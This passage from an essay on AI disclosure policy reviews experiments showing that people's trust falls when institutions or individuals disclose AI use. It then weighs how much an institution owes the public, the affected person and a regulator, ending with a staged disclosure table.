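Besides gaming and trade secrets, fear of a backlash explains some of the silence in the cases so far, including that of the universities that contacted Virginia Tech. Institutions seldom give this reason for secrecy, but experiments suggest that the fear is realistic.

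Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested whether people lose trust in someone who discloses using AI. Trust fell in all 13 of their experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants, according to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

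Trust in people who disclosed using AI fell even when they said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves, and it fell whether disclosure was compulsory or voluntary. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to a belief that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the work. In a blog post on the research, Glessmer (2025) notes that people trusted AI working alone more than they trusted a person who disclosed AI help. If the same is true of institutions, those that share decisions between software and people could lose more trust by being honest about it than those that automate everything.

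Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. Ober gives no figure for this, but suppose disclosure lowers trust in an institution by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 40. Silence then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%. An institution that cares only about its reputation may therefore stay silent even though it knows exposure would be worse than disclosure.

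Long (2025) found a similar trade-off in *The disclosure dilemma*, an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 participants. When the source disclosed at the start that AI had written a message, people found the message less credible and retained 17% less information, but the institution kept its credibility. When people learned about the AI afterwards, they trusted the source much less. They had not suspected AI until they were told, so an institution that hid its use of AI might well have gone undetected.

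The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a detailed account of how AI had contributed to news articles lowered readers' trust and their willingness to subscribe. A one-line notice had about the same effect as no notice. An institution that wants to appear open without losing trust therefore has a reason to disclose that it uses software but not how much the software does, as UNC did with its sentence about "data points". However, readers who got the detailed account also checked the sources most often, so some of the lost trust may have been healthy caution.

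These experiments tested teachers, designers, firms and publishers, so the size of the effect could be different for admissions offices or immigration officials. A fear of losing trust explains secrecy but does not justify it, because a university that would lose applicants' trust by revealing how it assesses them is relying on their ignorance.

### Whether people understand human decisions any better

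The best argument for secrecy to preserve trust is that people's distrust is mistaken. They may object to software because they cannot see how it decides, while wrongly believing they know how a human expert would.

*Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues on how well people think they understand decisions made by experts and algorithms. Participants read that either an expert or an algorithm would assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease in a scan or choose a job candidate from a video interview, and they reported understanding the expert's process better. Other participants first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would decide. This lowered their ratings of their understanding of both, but more for the expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared. Bonezzi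 and colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that an expert does the same.

They conclude that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate human experts may harm society. Young replies that this argument requires clear evidence of the algorithm's accuracy, and an institution cannot give the public that evidence while keeping everything secret. The finding is also a reason to ask people for better explanations, and it does not support hiding which decisions people made.

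Software's decisions can be easier to investigate than a person's. Princeton CITP's *Algorithms can be more accountable than people* points out that a biased official can lie about their reasons or not know them. An investigator can rerun software with the applicant's sex or race changed and see whether the result changes. This works only if the institution gives someone access. Institutions choose whether to keep their software secret, and using a computer doesn't force them to.

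A reader's comment on that article describes a limit of publishing formulas. The reader's aunt, a biology professor, once supplied her students' marks and asked for weights that would give certain students the grades she had already chosen. If she had published those weights, they would have looked like a neutral rule, and nobody could have detected the trick without knowing how she had arrived at them.

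### Disclosure to the public, to the person affected or to a regulator

De Laat begins by assuming that institutions should disclose everything to everyone, including their data and formulas, then considers the objections. Personal data could leak if anyone could inspect the training data. People could game a public formula. If a profile counted a person's religion or race against them, publishing it could spread prejudice. Companies would also resist disclosure, and he doubts governments could soon overcome this. He concludes that only oversight bodies should normally see everything, and that people affected by a decision should get a full explanation of it.

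An explanation helps the person affected to correct a mistake in their own case. De Laat accepts that it may also give them some clues for gaming the software next time, but he considers the risk small. However, explanations of single decisions don't reveal patterns, such as a tendency to reject women more often than equally good men.

A regulator can look for such patterns and test the formula on thousands of cases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed the IRS's inventory of 126 uses of AI and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research. A GAO supplement (2026) gives the public details of 57 uses. GAO can therefore examine work that the IRS can't safely describe to taxpayers.

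The main objection to relying on a regulator is that the public cannot tell whether the regulator is doing its job. New York's state auditors could discover how much the city's enforcement agency had missed partly because employers had published their hiring audits. If the employers had shown those audits only to the agency, its mistakes might have stayed hidden.

A regulator may also lack independence. Williamson and Chen (2026), in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*, argue that American tax administration is becoming politicised. If they are right, a secret selection formula could also hide the targeting of political opponents, and an inspector who answers to the same government might be reluctant to report it. Cofone and Strandburg warn that every intermediary creates a new principal-agent problem, because it has interests of its own. They think a government agency is better suited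 to checking companies than to checking the government. Independent auditors can check either, but it matters who pays them. Any of these checkers may need to understand both data science and the field in which the decision is made, such as lending or child protection.

De Laat sees his conclusion as provisional. If designers made understandable software that resisted gaming, he would open it to the public. He also warns that access achieves little if even experts cannot interpret a model, and he would prefer an understandable model to a slightly more accurate one that nobody can explain.

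His reasons for excluding the public apply to training data and formulas much more than to the delegated share. The number of files that staff read contains no personal data and reveals no formula. A staged system could therefore give each audience different information:

| Information | The public | The person affected | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of software | Yes | Yes, before the decision | Yes |
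| Delegated share and overrides | Yes, unless a large share would invite gaming that the institution cannot prevent | Whether a person read their file | The records behind the figures |
| Error rates for each group | Yes | Yes, as members of the public | The method and the data |
| Formula | Only the parts that are hard to game and are not trade secrets | The factors that mattered in their case | All of it |
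| Training data | Sources and how well they represent applicants | Their own data | All of it |

The exception for a large share should be narrow. Before relying on it, an institution would have to show the regulator that a trick exists, that people cannot catch it by rereading a sample of files, and that the harm outweighs the public's interest in knowing who decides. The regulator would also have to check the shares that other institutions publish. Otherwise, a university whose software reads 60% of its files could claim that it reads only 10%.
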